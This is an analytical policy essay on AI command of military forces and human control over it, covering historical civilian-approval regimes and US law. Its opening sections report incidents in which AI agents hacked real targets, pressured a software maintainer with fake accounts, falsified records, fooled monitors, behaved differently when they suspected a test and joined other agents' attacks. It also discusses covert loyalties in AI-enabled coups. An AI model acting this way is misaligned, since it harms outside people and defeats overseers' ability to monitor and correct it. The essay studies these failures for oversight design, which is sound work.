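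OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it to four kinds of misaligned behaviour: gaming the score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. One agent noted that its users had not asked it to attack Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A nuclear crew would have asked for an authentication code, but these agents had no reliable way to tell an order from another agent's message.

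The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

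Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so the institute checked whether that explained the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a safe simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model still continued the attack every time, though when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays. That instruction was in the model's summary of its earlier work, and an order from the user might have had more effect.

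Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it interprets evidence in whatever way lets it finish the task. In September, Anthropic had similarly blamed biased reasoning and recklessness for four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that a partner had wrongly connected to the internet. Some models behaved worse than others. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, but in reruns it attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized it to.

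Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions on data, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less serious than the hacking incidents. But some of it occurred while the company was using Claude for its own work, so the problem is not confined to hacking tests.

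### The model's inputs for an AI commander

A computer can record every message and order an AI commander sends, while a general's superiors may never learn what he was thinking. But finding trouble in those records is much harder than making them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized break-ins and missed one from January 2026. It then searched 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out. No human staff could read that many, so an army would also need AI to monitor its AI commanders.

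The monitoring AI can be fooled. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. AI agents can also falsify records. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An army would need to keep its records where the AI commander could not change them.

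The chance of disobedience is easier to measure in an AI than in a general, because testers can run an AI through the same simulated battle 500 times and count how often it exceeds its orders. In a set of 100 simulated scenarios, each repeated several times, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs. An army could use results like these to reject one version and accept another.

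A model with no failures in 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. The army might be able to do that many in a simulator, but it would only learn how the model behaves there.

The model may behave differently in a war than in a test. The newer Claude models, which attacked less, also noted more often that they might be in a test of whether they keep to the limits people set. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the models had improved or were better at recognizing the test. Officers also behave better during inspections, but their superiors can judge them by years of ordinary days as well. Anthropic admits that its own checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and says that building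 tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

An AI commander is steadier than a person in some ways, because it doesn't tire, panic or want revenge. In Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, American Marines killed 24 civilians after a roadside bomb killed one of their own. An AI commander would have no friend to avenge. But the agents in the 2026 incidents went too far because they kept trying to complete a task, not because of fear or anger.

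**The power to punish.** An AI commander has no career to lose and no fear of prison. In the formula, P is close to zero, so catching it more often does not make it more obedient. If its aims differ at all from its orders, it will exceed those orders whenever it can. Monitoring can then help only by stopping an action before it happens or by showing the developers what to fix. Reviewing strikes the next morning may be enough to keep a general obedient, but an AI commander needs a check before the strike, and a lock provides one.

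AI companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion after the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Developers do have powers over an AI that no government has over a general. They can retrain it or shut down every copy, and OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the July attack. Penalties in training can also make a behaviour less likely, somewhat as punishment does. But a penalty can teach an agent to hide what it did. When the OpenAI agents expected the scorer to mark them down for cheating, many looked for ways to alter the record. Those that explained why were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

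A government could punish the officer who gave the AI its mission. That would give him a strong reason to set careful limits and check the AI's work, but it would not deter the AI from breaking those limits.

A rogue commander needs other people's help, as he would have needed it for the Tokyo raid, and any of them may refuse or report him. Copies of one AI model are a much weaker check on each other. Of the 533 OpenAI agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

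### From hacking exercises to an air campaign

None of these agents commanded weapons. Their developers and testers had told them to hack, often with safeguards off, and some of the tasks had no permitted solution. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings apply outside cybersecurity exercises. An army might also use narrow planning software that works quite differently from a general-purpose language model, and these tests would reveal little about such software.

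Anthropic thinks such misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This is much less reassuring for an AI commander than for an office assistant, because a commander's ordinary work would be planning attacks. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. Those safeguards screen for hacking, so an army would need its own equivalent for air strikes, and might be tempted to loosen it if it kept blocking lawful orders.

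The impossible tasks are probably the closest parallel. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 hacking tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A military mission can also turn out to be impossible. In the imagined air campaign, the enemy might move its aircraft to the neighbouring country that the AI must stay out of. A sensible officer would report that he can't complete the mission within his orders, but an AI that has learned to keep trying might look for a way across the border. Its developers would need to train it to report failure and avoid penalizing it for doing so.

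An AI commander might also treat a real war as another exercise, because armies would train and test it mostly in simulated wars. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that its surroundings must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year. According to OpenAI figures cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. Nobody knows what the rate would be for a military system.

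An AI commander might have fewer ways to misbehave than these agents did. They worked on computers with many unintended openings, and the tests rewarded them for finding such openings. An AI commander would have less room to improvise if it could only send requests to launchers that checked each one against a permit. The 2026 incidents would be much more relevant if it could also search the internet, write software and message other agents.

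These incidents show that an army can't assume a capable model will stay within its limits just because someone has written them down, though they don't give a failure rate for military AI. Mission command depends on both directing subordinates towards a task and enforcing what they must not do. Before any of the incidents happened, Shanahan (2025) warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that with AI agents, enforcement would be far harder than direction. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who had led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software used in Iran.

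### Whether the case needs nuclear weapons at all

Armies give officers more freedom as they show they will use it well, and supervise a new lieutenant more closely than a colonel. By that standard, they have reason to restrict an AI commander, which has a short record, can't be punished, and may have behaved well in tests mainly because it recognized them as tests. This argument doesn't depend on the precedent of permissive action links, on AI being as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, or on public horror of AI.

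But militaries have long used weapons that punishment could not deter. A naval mine explodes without anyone giving the order, and the Patriot missile system could fire by itself in automatic mode. Commanders accepted these weapons because they thought they could predict how the weapons would behave, though they were sometimes wrong about the Patriot. People are less predictable, but militaries can give them reasons to obey. An AI commander would be flexible enough to surprise its superiors, as a person can, and the threat of a court-martial would not deter it. Together, these problems make a stronger case for a lock than either would alone.

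Kennedy's locks stayed on nuclear weapons however well their crews behaved, but restrictions based on a lack of trust should loosen as an AI system builds up a good record, and tighten again when its developers replace it with a new version. They could also vary by task, so that an AI with a good record of defending airfields might still need permission to attack them. This flexibility suits software that changes quickly, but it also makes the restrictions easier to abandon, because an army that badly wants to use its AI commander can always decide that the record is good enough.

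Engineers could still borrow from nuclear history the use of separate custody, authenticated orders and locks that work even if the commander is disloyal. The 2026 incidents also give officers some reason to distrust an AI commander as they once distrusted allied pilots, though officers who have seen one help win a war may well feel differently.

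## When political leaders keep conventional force under their own approval

Presidents have sometimes required their own approval for conventional attacks, although the weapons carried no taboo and the officers had done nothing in particular to lose their trust. They relied on procedures rather than coded locks. Their reasons for keeping this control, and for giving it up, are probably the best guide to how a political leader would treat an AI commander.

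### Johnson's Tuesday lunches

President Lyndon Johnson's bombing campaign against North Vietnam, Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 to October 1968. No earlier president had involved himself so much in choosing targets and tactics, according to *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history (Thompson, 2000). Johnson boasted that his generals could not bomb "the smallest outhouse" without checking with him (*Rolling Thunder*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005).

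Commanders in the Pacific proposed targets, and the Joint Chiefs, the Pentagon's civilian staff and the State Department each reviewed the list. The targets that remained went to a Tuesday lunch at the White House, which military officers seldom attended. Parks (1982) explains in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* that a single sheet of paper for each target gave its military value, the risk to American aircrews, the likely civilian casualties and the danger to people from other countries. The guests graded the targets, and President Johnson looked at the average grades before choosing. He and his advisers could also set the date, route, weapons and number of aircraft.

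Yet this procedure covered very little of the bombing. In 1966 American aircraft flew 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam, and only about 1,000 went to the 22 fixed targets the White House had authorized. On most of the others, pilots looked for lorries and trains along the supply routes. Johnson controlled those flights by setting geographic limits. Pilots needed White House approval to attack anything within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of Haiphong, the main port, and they had to stay out of a buffer zone along the Chinese border.

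Johnson feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war. He also worried about how people at home and abroad would react to civilian deaths, which became the main test for approving a target. His limits were stricter than the law required. The Pentagon's general counsel had cleared the Joint Chiefs' original list of 94 targets, but Johnson rejected it.

His caution led to the loss of aircraft and lives. In April 1965 the Americans found North Vietnam's first site for surface-to-air missiles, but Washington would not let them attack it, and in July a missile shot down an American fighter. Navy pilots once found 111 of the missiles on railway wagons near Hanoi and could not get permission to bomb them. In September 1967, officials called off a raid on the main enemy fighter base because American diplomats had assured a European visitor that his aircraft could safely use it.

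President Nixon gave up much of this control in 1972, after North Vietnam invaded the South with about 120,000 troops. He asked his new air commander, General John Vogt, what he needed, and Vogt asked to choose his own targets. According to *Linebacker and the Law of War* (Parks, 1983), Nixon agreed at once. Commanders now picked targets from an approved list and gave the Joint Chiefs 24 hours' notice. But the Haiphong docks stayed off the list, and Nixon allowed no strikes around Hanoi or Haiphong while he was visiting the Soviet Union.

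The invasion had made delay more dangerous, and a clash with China or the Soviet Union seemed less likely now that Nixon was negotiating with both. Laser-guided bombs also made it easier to give commanders more freedom. Planners had estimated that as many as 23,000 civilians could die if an attack on the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant broke its dam. Washington approved the raid on condition that the dam stayed intact, and pilots put twelve bombs through the roof of the turbine building without damaging the dam. An AI commander that proved as precise might be given more freedom for the same reason.

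### A general who guessed what the president wanted

Vogt's predecessor, General John Lavelle, lost his command because of 28 missions that the Air Force judged unauthorized. His pilots could strike an air-defence site in the southern part of North Vietnam only if it fired at them or was "activated against" them, which normally meant that its radar had locked on to an aircraft. Late in 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their radars, so a missile crew could track an aircraft and leave its own radar off until the last moment. Lavelle concluded that every site was now always activated against his pilots. He ordered strikes on that basis, but refused to attack 60 tanks because his authority covered only air defences.

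In *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, Clodfelter (2026) argues that Lavelle was doing what Nixon wanted. On a White House tape from February 1972, Nixon told his ambassador to South Vietnam that the American commander there "can hit SAM sites, period" (surface-to-air missile sites), and that nobody should announce it, because he was about to visit China and did not want the raids to become news. Accurate summaries of about 70% of the disputed strikes went up the chain of command to Nixon, and no complaint came back. Nixon still told the press that Lavelle had exceeded his authority.

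Clodfelter is arguing for restoring Lavelle's rank, a process Congress has only partly completed. But the tape is strong evidence that a president may make his own rules unclear. Fear of blame led Johnson to approve targets himself, while it led Nixon to secretly loosen the rules. A leader in Nixon's position might deliberately leave an AI commander's limits vague.

An AI commander might also reason, as Lavelle did, that a condition meant to be met only occasionally is now always met. The record could then mislead anyone who checked it. The form on which Lavelle's analysts reported missions had boxes for missiles, guns and enemy fighters, but none for radar. After being ordered not to report "no reaction", they ticked the box for anti-aircraft guns, whether or not any had fired.

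### Drone strikes outside war zones

Recent presidents have changed the rules for killing suspected terrorists several times. The table shows what needed the president's approval under each set.

| Year | President | What needed his approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Obama | Each agency's plan for strikes outside war zones |
| 2017 | Trump | Action against a group not already approved, and some cases that remain secret |
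| 2022 | Biden | Strikes outside conventional war zones |
| 2025 | Trump | Reportedly nothing, if the target already had an official terrorist designation |

The process was slowest under Obama. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* cites a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when all seven decision makers, including the president, had to agree to an attack. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required lawyers and two committees of senior officials to review an agency's plan before the president decided on it. The plan had to state how long the authority would last and, except in extraordinary circumstances, require "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt.

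Trump's first set of rules mainly changed who decided on strikes. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) let agency heads propose a "persistent campaign" and say how far down the power to approve strikes should go. It kept the requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Kokotakis (2023) reports in *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* that Biden took back the decision in 2022.

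In February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to target. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* reports that the directive included a condition about terrorist designations. A senior defence official told CBS News that a quicker process could weaken terrorist groups faster, but that it also raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

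The last three changes each followed a change of president, so they seem to reflect the leader's attitude at least as much as the threat. Even the stricter presidents limited their control to places where the United States was doing little fighting. Biden's rules treated Iraq and Syria as war zones. ClickOnDetroit's *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use* (2022) notes that American forces killed three Islamic State leaders in Syria in the kind of operation that did not necessarily need his approval. Commanders also generally did not need White House approval for strikes to defend troops in imminent danger.

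### Cyber operations

Obama also kept cyber attacks under close control. His secret directive of October 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval, except in emergencies, for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States.

Trump replaced it in August 2018 with a memorandum, NSPM-13. Lawfare's *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that the memorandum let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Whoever received that authority could also decide coordination and approval questions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council. In 2017 Feaver and Geers had expected any advance authority for cyber commanders to be mostly defensive, but this delegation also covered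 attacks.

The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022. According to The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware*, officials wanted to keep operations from disrupting American spying or diplomacy and from angering countries whose networks the attacks passed through. In a statement carried by WisPolitics, Representative Mike Gallagher urged Biden to leave the policy alone because it gave the Pentagon "speed and agility". Later press reports suggested the Pentagon would keep most of its authority. The rules are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which operations need the president's approval.

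The public argument for delegating approval of cyber operations was speed, but the number of operations probably mattered too. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a strategy of engaging its adversaries continually. A president has time to study a rare attack on a foreign power station, but not every step of daily operations on foreign networks.

### Hijacked airliners

On 11 September 2001, the longest warning air defenders received about any of the four hijacked airliners was just under nine minutes. *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history (Jones 2011), adds that they learned of the last hijacking only after the aircraft had crashed. The military had no formal rules for responding to hijackers who meant to use an airliner as a weapon.

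Within days of the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized two Air Force generals, one responsible for the continental United States and one for Alaska, to order fighters to shoot down an airliner if an attack was seconds away. A separate command covered Hawaii. General Ralph Eberhart, the head of North American air defence, told the New York Times, "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president" (*Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*, 2001).

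Bush delegated the decision only for cases in which asking him would take too long, as Eisenhower had done with nuclear air defence. He also delegated it to very few people, so a fighter pilot could not decide alone to kill a few hundred passengers, even though he would be closest to the aircraft. False alarms were common because any airliner with a broken radio had become suspect, and fighters took off several times in two weeks to investigate harmless flights.

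Germany put less weight on speed. In 2006 its constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, reasoning that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save other people. In 2013 the court ruled that only the whole cabinet could deploy the armed forces in such a domestic emergency, even when time was short.

Drones have no passengers, and American commanders have much more freedom to stop them. The Department of Defense's 2026 *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* gives commanders "more decision-making space" when a drone threatens a site. The time pressure is similar, so the difference in harm probably explains much of the difference in who may decide.

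### Armies that frighten their own governments

Some rulers worry more that their soldiers will stage a coup than that they will attack a foreign city. These rulers may keep live ammunition in guarded depots, so that a regiment cannot fight until someone outside it releases the ammunition. The United States applies the same idea when it keeps nuclear bombs in its own vaults at allied air bases. But restricting ammunition can weaken an army, because soldiers who seldom fire live rounds shoot badly, and a regiment under surprise attack may lose its position before the ammunition arrives.

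Rulers also divide their forces so that one part can stop another. Saudi Arabia has a National Guard separate from its army. Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his army. In 2019 the two forces joined to remove him, and in 2023 they went to war with each other.

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied how precautions against coups affect armies in battle, comparing North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their war in the 1980s. Rulers who feared a coup tended to promote officers for loyalty, limit training, make commanders refer decisions to their superiors and discourage them from sharing information. Their armies struggled to carry out complex operations, even when they had plenty of modern weapons.

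South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had survived two attempts to remove him before the battle of Ap Bac in January 1963. His troops outnumbered about 350 guerrillas by roughly four to one and had helicopters and armoured vehicles. But the province chief who commanded some of those troops, whom Diem had chosen for loyalty, was slow to send them forward, and the guerrillas escaped. Diem's generals overthrew and killed him that November despite his precautions.

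North Vietnam's army had political officers who monitored the troops' loyalty, and it still fought well. The country's leaders had little fear of a coup, so they could train units hard and let commanders adapt their plans. Political supervision does not have to ruin an army, as long as its main purpose is not to keep the army weak.

Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls when he began to fear defeat by Iran more than he feared his own generals. After serious losses in 1986, he gave his best commanders more freedom and let selected units rehearse large attacks. In April 1988, these forces retook the Faw peninsula in about a day and a half. After the war, he tightened control again.

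### The Party and the gun

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. China's armed forces still serve the Communist Party rather than the state. In each major unit, a political commissar shares authority with the commander, and a Party committee makes the important decisions. The commissar's role is a little like that of the second person in the two-person rule, but it also covers ordinary military business.

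In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an AI commander. It directed all branches of the armed forces in large computer wargames without human intervention. The researchers could give it the temperament of different kinds of general. According to the newspaper, it was confined to the laboratory because the Communist Party's rule did not allow a machine to command real forces.

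This is the closest thing to a public case of a government keeping an AI out of command for political reasons, but it is weak evidence. An experimental program that had only played wargames would have stayed in the laboratory in any country. The researchers reportedly built it because too few senior officers were available for simulations, so they may never have meant it for war.

Mao's principle also does not clearly count against AI. It requires the Party to control whoever gives the orders, and Party leaders, who have had trouble with their generals, might decide that software is easier to control. In October 2025 the Party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. The official charges concerned corruption, but the commission's chairman, Xi Jinping, evidently did not think he could rely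 on the officers.

### Soldiers who cannot mutiny

A ruler who fears his army has a reason to want an AI army instead. Drones have no ambitions, and no relatives in a crowd he might order them to disperse. He could train them as much as he liked and put them all under one command, without the precautions that made Diem's army ineffective. On this view, fear of a coup would speed up the adoption of AI commanders.

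In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. A head of government could use obedient AI forces to stay in office illegally. Someone who helped to build the software could also give it a hidden loyalty to himself.

The risk that an AI is secretly loyal to someone else is the best argument against a ruler's belief that machines would make him safe. Human troops may refuse to follow a plotter. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Members of the Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. If an AI had commanded those troops, the plotters might have needed only the AI's keys to order the assault.

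A ruler who understood this would want strong negative control over an AI commander to guard against his own engineers and key holders. Suppose five officials each hold a key and any three can sign a permit. If each has a one-in-100 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are disloyal is about one in 100,000. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being out of reach in a war, the chance that fewer than three can sign is a little under 1%. With one key holder, the risks would be one in 100 and one in ten, so sharing the keys helps with both "always" and "never". The assumption of independence is weak, however, because people who plan a coup recruit one another.

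Shared keys would also restrain the ruler, so he might prefer to hold the only key. This would satisfy the definition of negative control, since nobody could attack without his authority, but it would not stop him from attacking his own citizens. A democracy would have to decide separately which orders its AI commander must refuse, no matter who gives them.

### What a large war would leave

A political leader can approve attacks one by one only when there are few of them, and a large war produces too many almost immediately. In 1966 Johnson's White House authorized, on average, fewer than one fixed target every two weeks. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Spending five minutes on each would have taken a president 83 hours.

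The leader can still approve a plan, and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, thinks approval might one day work this way even in nuclear war. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he imagines a president giving one "overall blanket approval" for an option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and strike their own targets. Chris McGuire, another former official, insists that a human decide whether to start using nuclear weapons but expects delegation after that. There is little reason to expect leaders to control a conventional campaign more closely.

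Fear of political blame probably gives leaders less reason to keep control of strikes once a war is large. When a country is bombing a few suspected terrorists, one mistaken strike can dominate the news. In a war for survival, voters are more likely to blame a leader for losing than for a mistaken strike, so the leader may worry more about weapons going unused than about them hitting the wrong target.

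The risk of escalation is a more lasting reason for leaders to keep force under their own approval. Nixon kept a buffer zone along the Chinese border in 1972, though his commanders could strike inside it when they thought it necessary. A leader fighting a big war has good reason to require his own approval for strikes in certain places, and this takes little of his time if the list is short. For an AI commander, these would be the places its permit excluded, such as the neighbouring country in the imagined air campaign.

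Fear of a coup is the most persistent of these causes, because defeat can threaten a ruler's own position as well as his country. Stalin gave political commissars equal power with commanders in July 1941, weeks after Germany invaded. He took that power away in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, when he needed officers who could decide quickly. He and Saddam both loosened control only after terrible losses. A ruler in their position might keep an AI commander locked for the first year of a war and give it control of the army in the second.

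## How current law and policy separate nuclear from conventional weapons

Governments have begun to write down which decisions AI may make in war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their rules for conventional weapons are longer and much looser. If the preference behind nuclear controls carries over to AI command of conventional forces, these texts should show some sign of it.

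### The American promise on nuclear weapons

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Congress then wrote a version of the promise into Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. It also reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration, which disagrees with the Biden administration about much of AI policy, repeated the 2022 promise and added that it would apply "in all cases".

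"Positive human actions" seems to mean that somebody must do something before a weapon fires, so that silence or a missed deadline could never launch one. The Cold War rule that bombers turned back unless ordered to continue rested on the same idea. Section 1638 covers only carrying out the president's decision, while the promises of 2022 and 2026 also cover the information on which the president decides. Including that information is far more ambitious, because computers have filtered the data from warning satellites and radars for decades. An officer who passes on a machine's conclusion he cannot check still formally counts as a human in the loop.

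### What Directive 3000.09 asks

For conventional weapons, the main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The directive does not ban any weapon or require anyone to approve individual attacks.

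According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who takes the phrase to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who studies the battlefield and then releases a weapon to operate by itself can meet that standard.

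Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before they enter service. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, which fits the earlier finding that speed matters most in defence. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

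A good deal of the directive is negative control under another name:

- A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before going on.
- Its protection against tampering and hacking must match the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could do.
- Trained operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off.
- Officials must review it again if a change to its algorithms, targets or mission takes it well outside what they approved.

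The first is like the overnight permit described earlier, except that the weapon's designers build in the limits and nobody has to sign anything.

The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as "never engaging targets". This definition addresses the always/never dilemma and leans towards "always". Unlike the nuclear safety standards of 1968, the directive sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

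### Where an AI commander would fit

It is unclear whether the directive covers an AI commander, because the directive was written about weapons and an AI commander is mostly software at a headquarters. Tan is unsure which of the Pentagon's categories fits what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out operations in several steps.

Suppose the AI commander in the imagined air campaign sends one drone to destroy a particular radar. If reviewers look only at the drone, it may seem semi-autonomous, and so exempt from the senior review, because it attacks a target that something else has chosen. But the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets "selected by an operator", and it defines an operator as a person. On that reading, if software chose the radar, the AI commander and its drones together form an autonomous weapon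 and need approval from top Pentagon officials. The second reading fits the text better, though a programme manager short of time would have an obvious reason to prefer the first, since it avoids the review.

Even when a person chooses the target, that choice can become outdated. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. In Tan's hypothetical, a brigade launches a drone swarm twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance spots such a formation, and the tanks have scattered to take cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may pursue the tanks individually. An AI commander on a ten-day mission would face this problem every few minutes.

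### The memo, the contract dispute and the rewrite

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritized speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend. Under the earlier formula for judging a safeguard, this claim amounts to deciding in advance that delay does more harm than misbehaviour for every system. That may be true of a gun that shoots down drones over an air base, but it is a much bolder claim about software that directs five thousand weapons.

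*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang 2026) reports that Hegseth also told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This led to the dispute with Anthropic described earlier. The company kept its contractual limits, and the Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", and cited Directive 3000.09 for this principle. The directive contains no such rule, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further action from an operator. If the official described current practice accurately, Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would have changed little for the Pentagon in the short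 run. The Pentagon did not say that it wanted machines to kill without supervision, but its refusal to accept the ban suggests that it wanted to keep the option open. It may also simply have objected to a contractor setting limits on the armed forces. Nobody in the administration has publicly asked to keep the option of letting AI launch a nuclear weapon.

In NSPM-11, his memorandum of 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. Basumallik and colleagues quote one aim of these reviews, to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster, and it also restricts vendors' power to switch off military AI, but this aim comes close to stating the norm against unauthorized use.

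The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Under the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but that rule does not require it to tell the public.

People who know the directive well disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's previous update, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require by law that humans make the decision to use force. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Reliability and the ease of going to war are both somewhat different issues from unauthorized use.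 An AI that exceeded its orders could use a perfectly reliable weapon to hit a target no one had authorized.

### One bill with two rules

The sharpest contrast between nuclear and conventional weapons is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, which the committee approved on 10 June, by 18 votes to 9 according to Breaking Defense (2026). The draft would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that, for other lethal force, the draft would ban AI and autonomy only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive leaves that phrase undefined. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

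The provisions on conventional weapons still have some force. Liang lists requirements that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records would help show whether a machine made the decision to destroy a building, which the damage alone does not reveal. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. But the office that would check whether the weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

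The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, sorts weapons into two levels according to the danger to life if they fail. It would exempt a long list of weapons from its oversight rules, including mines and supervised defences against massed attacks. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, provided he told the defence committees and none of them objected within 30 days. Nobody has proposed a similar exemption that would let an AI launch nuclear weapons if it proved more reliable than the president.

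Under the Coons–Reed bill, an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant. That suits a missile better than a language model, because models with nearly the same name can behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and its successor Mythos 5.1 did in the simulated attacks described earlier. The bill does require further testing after changes, so a lot would depend on whether officials noticed that a small update had changed the model's behaviour.

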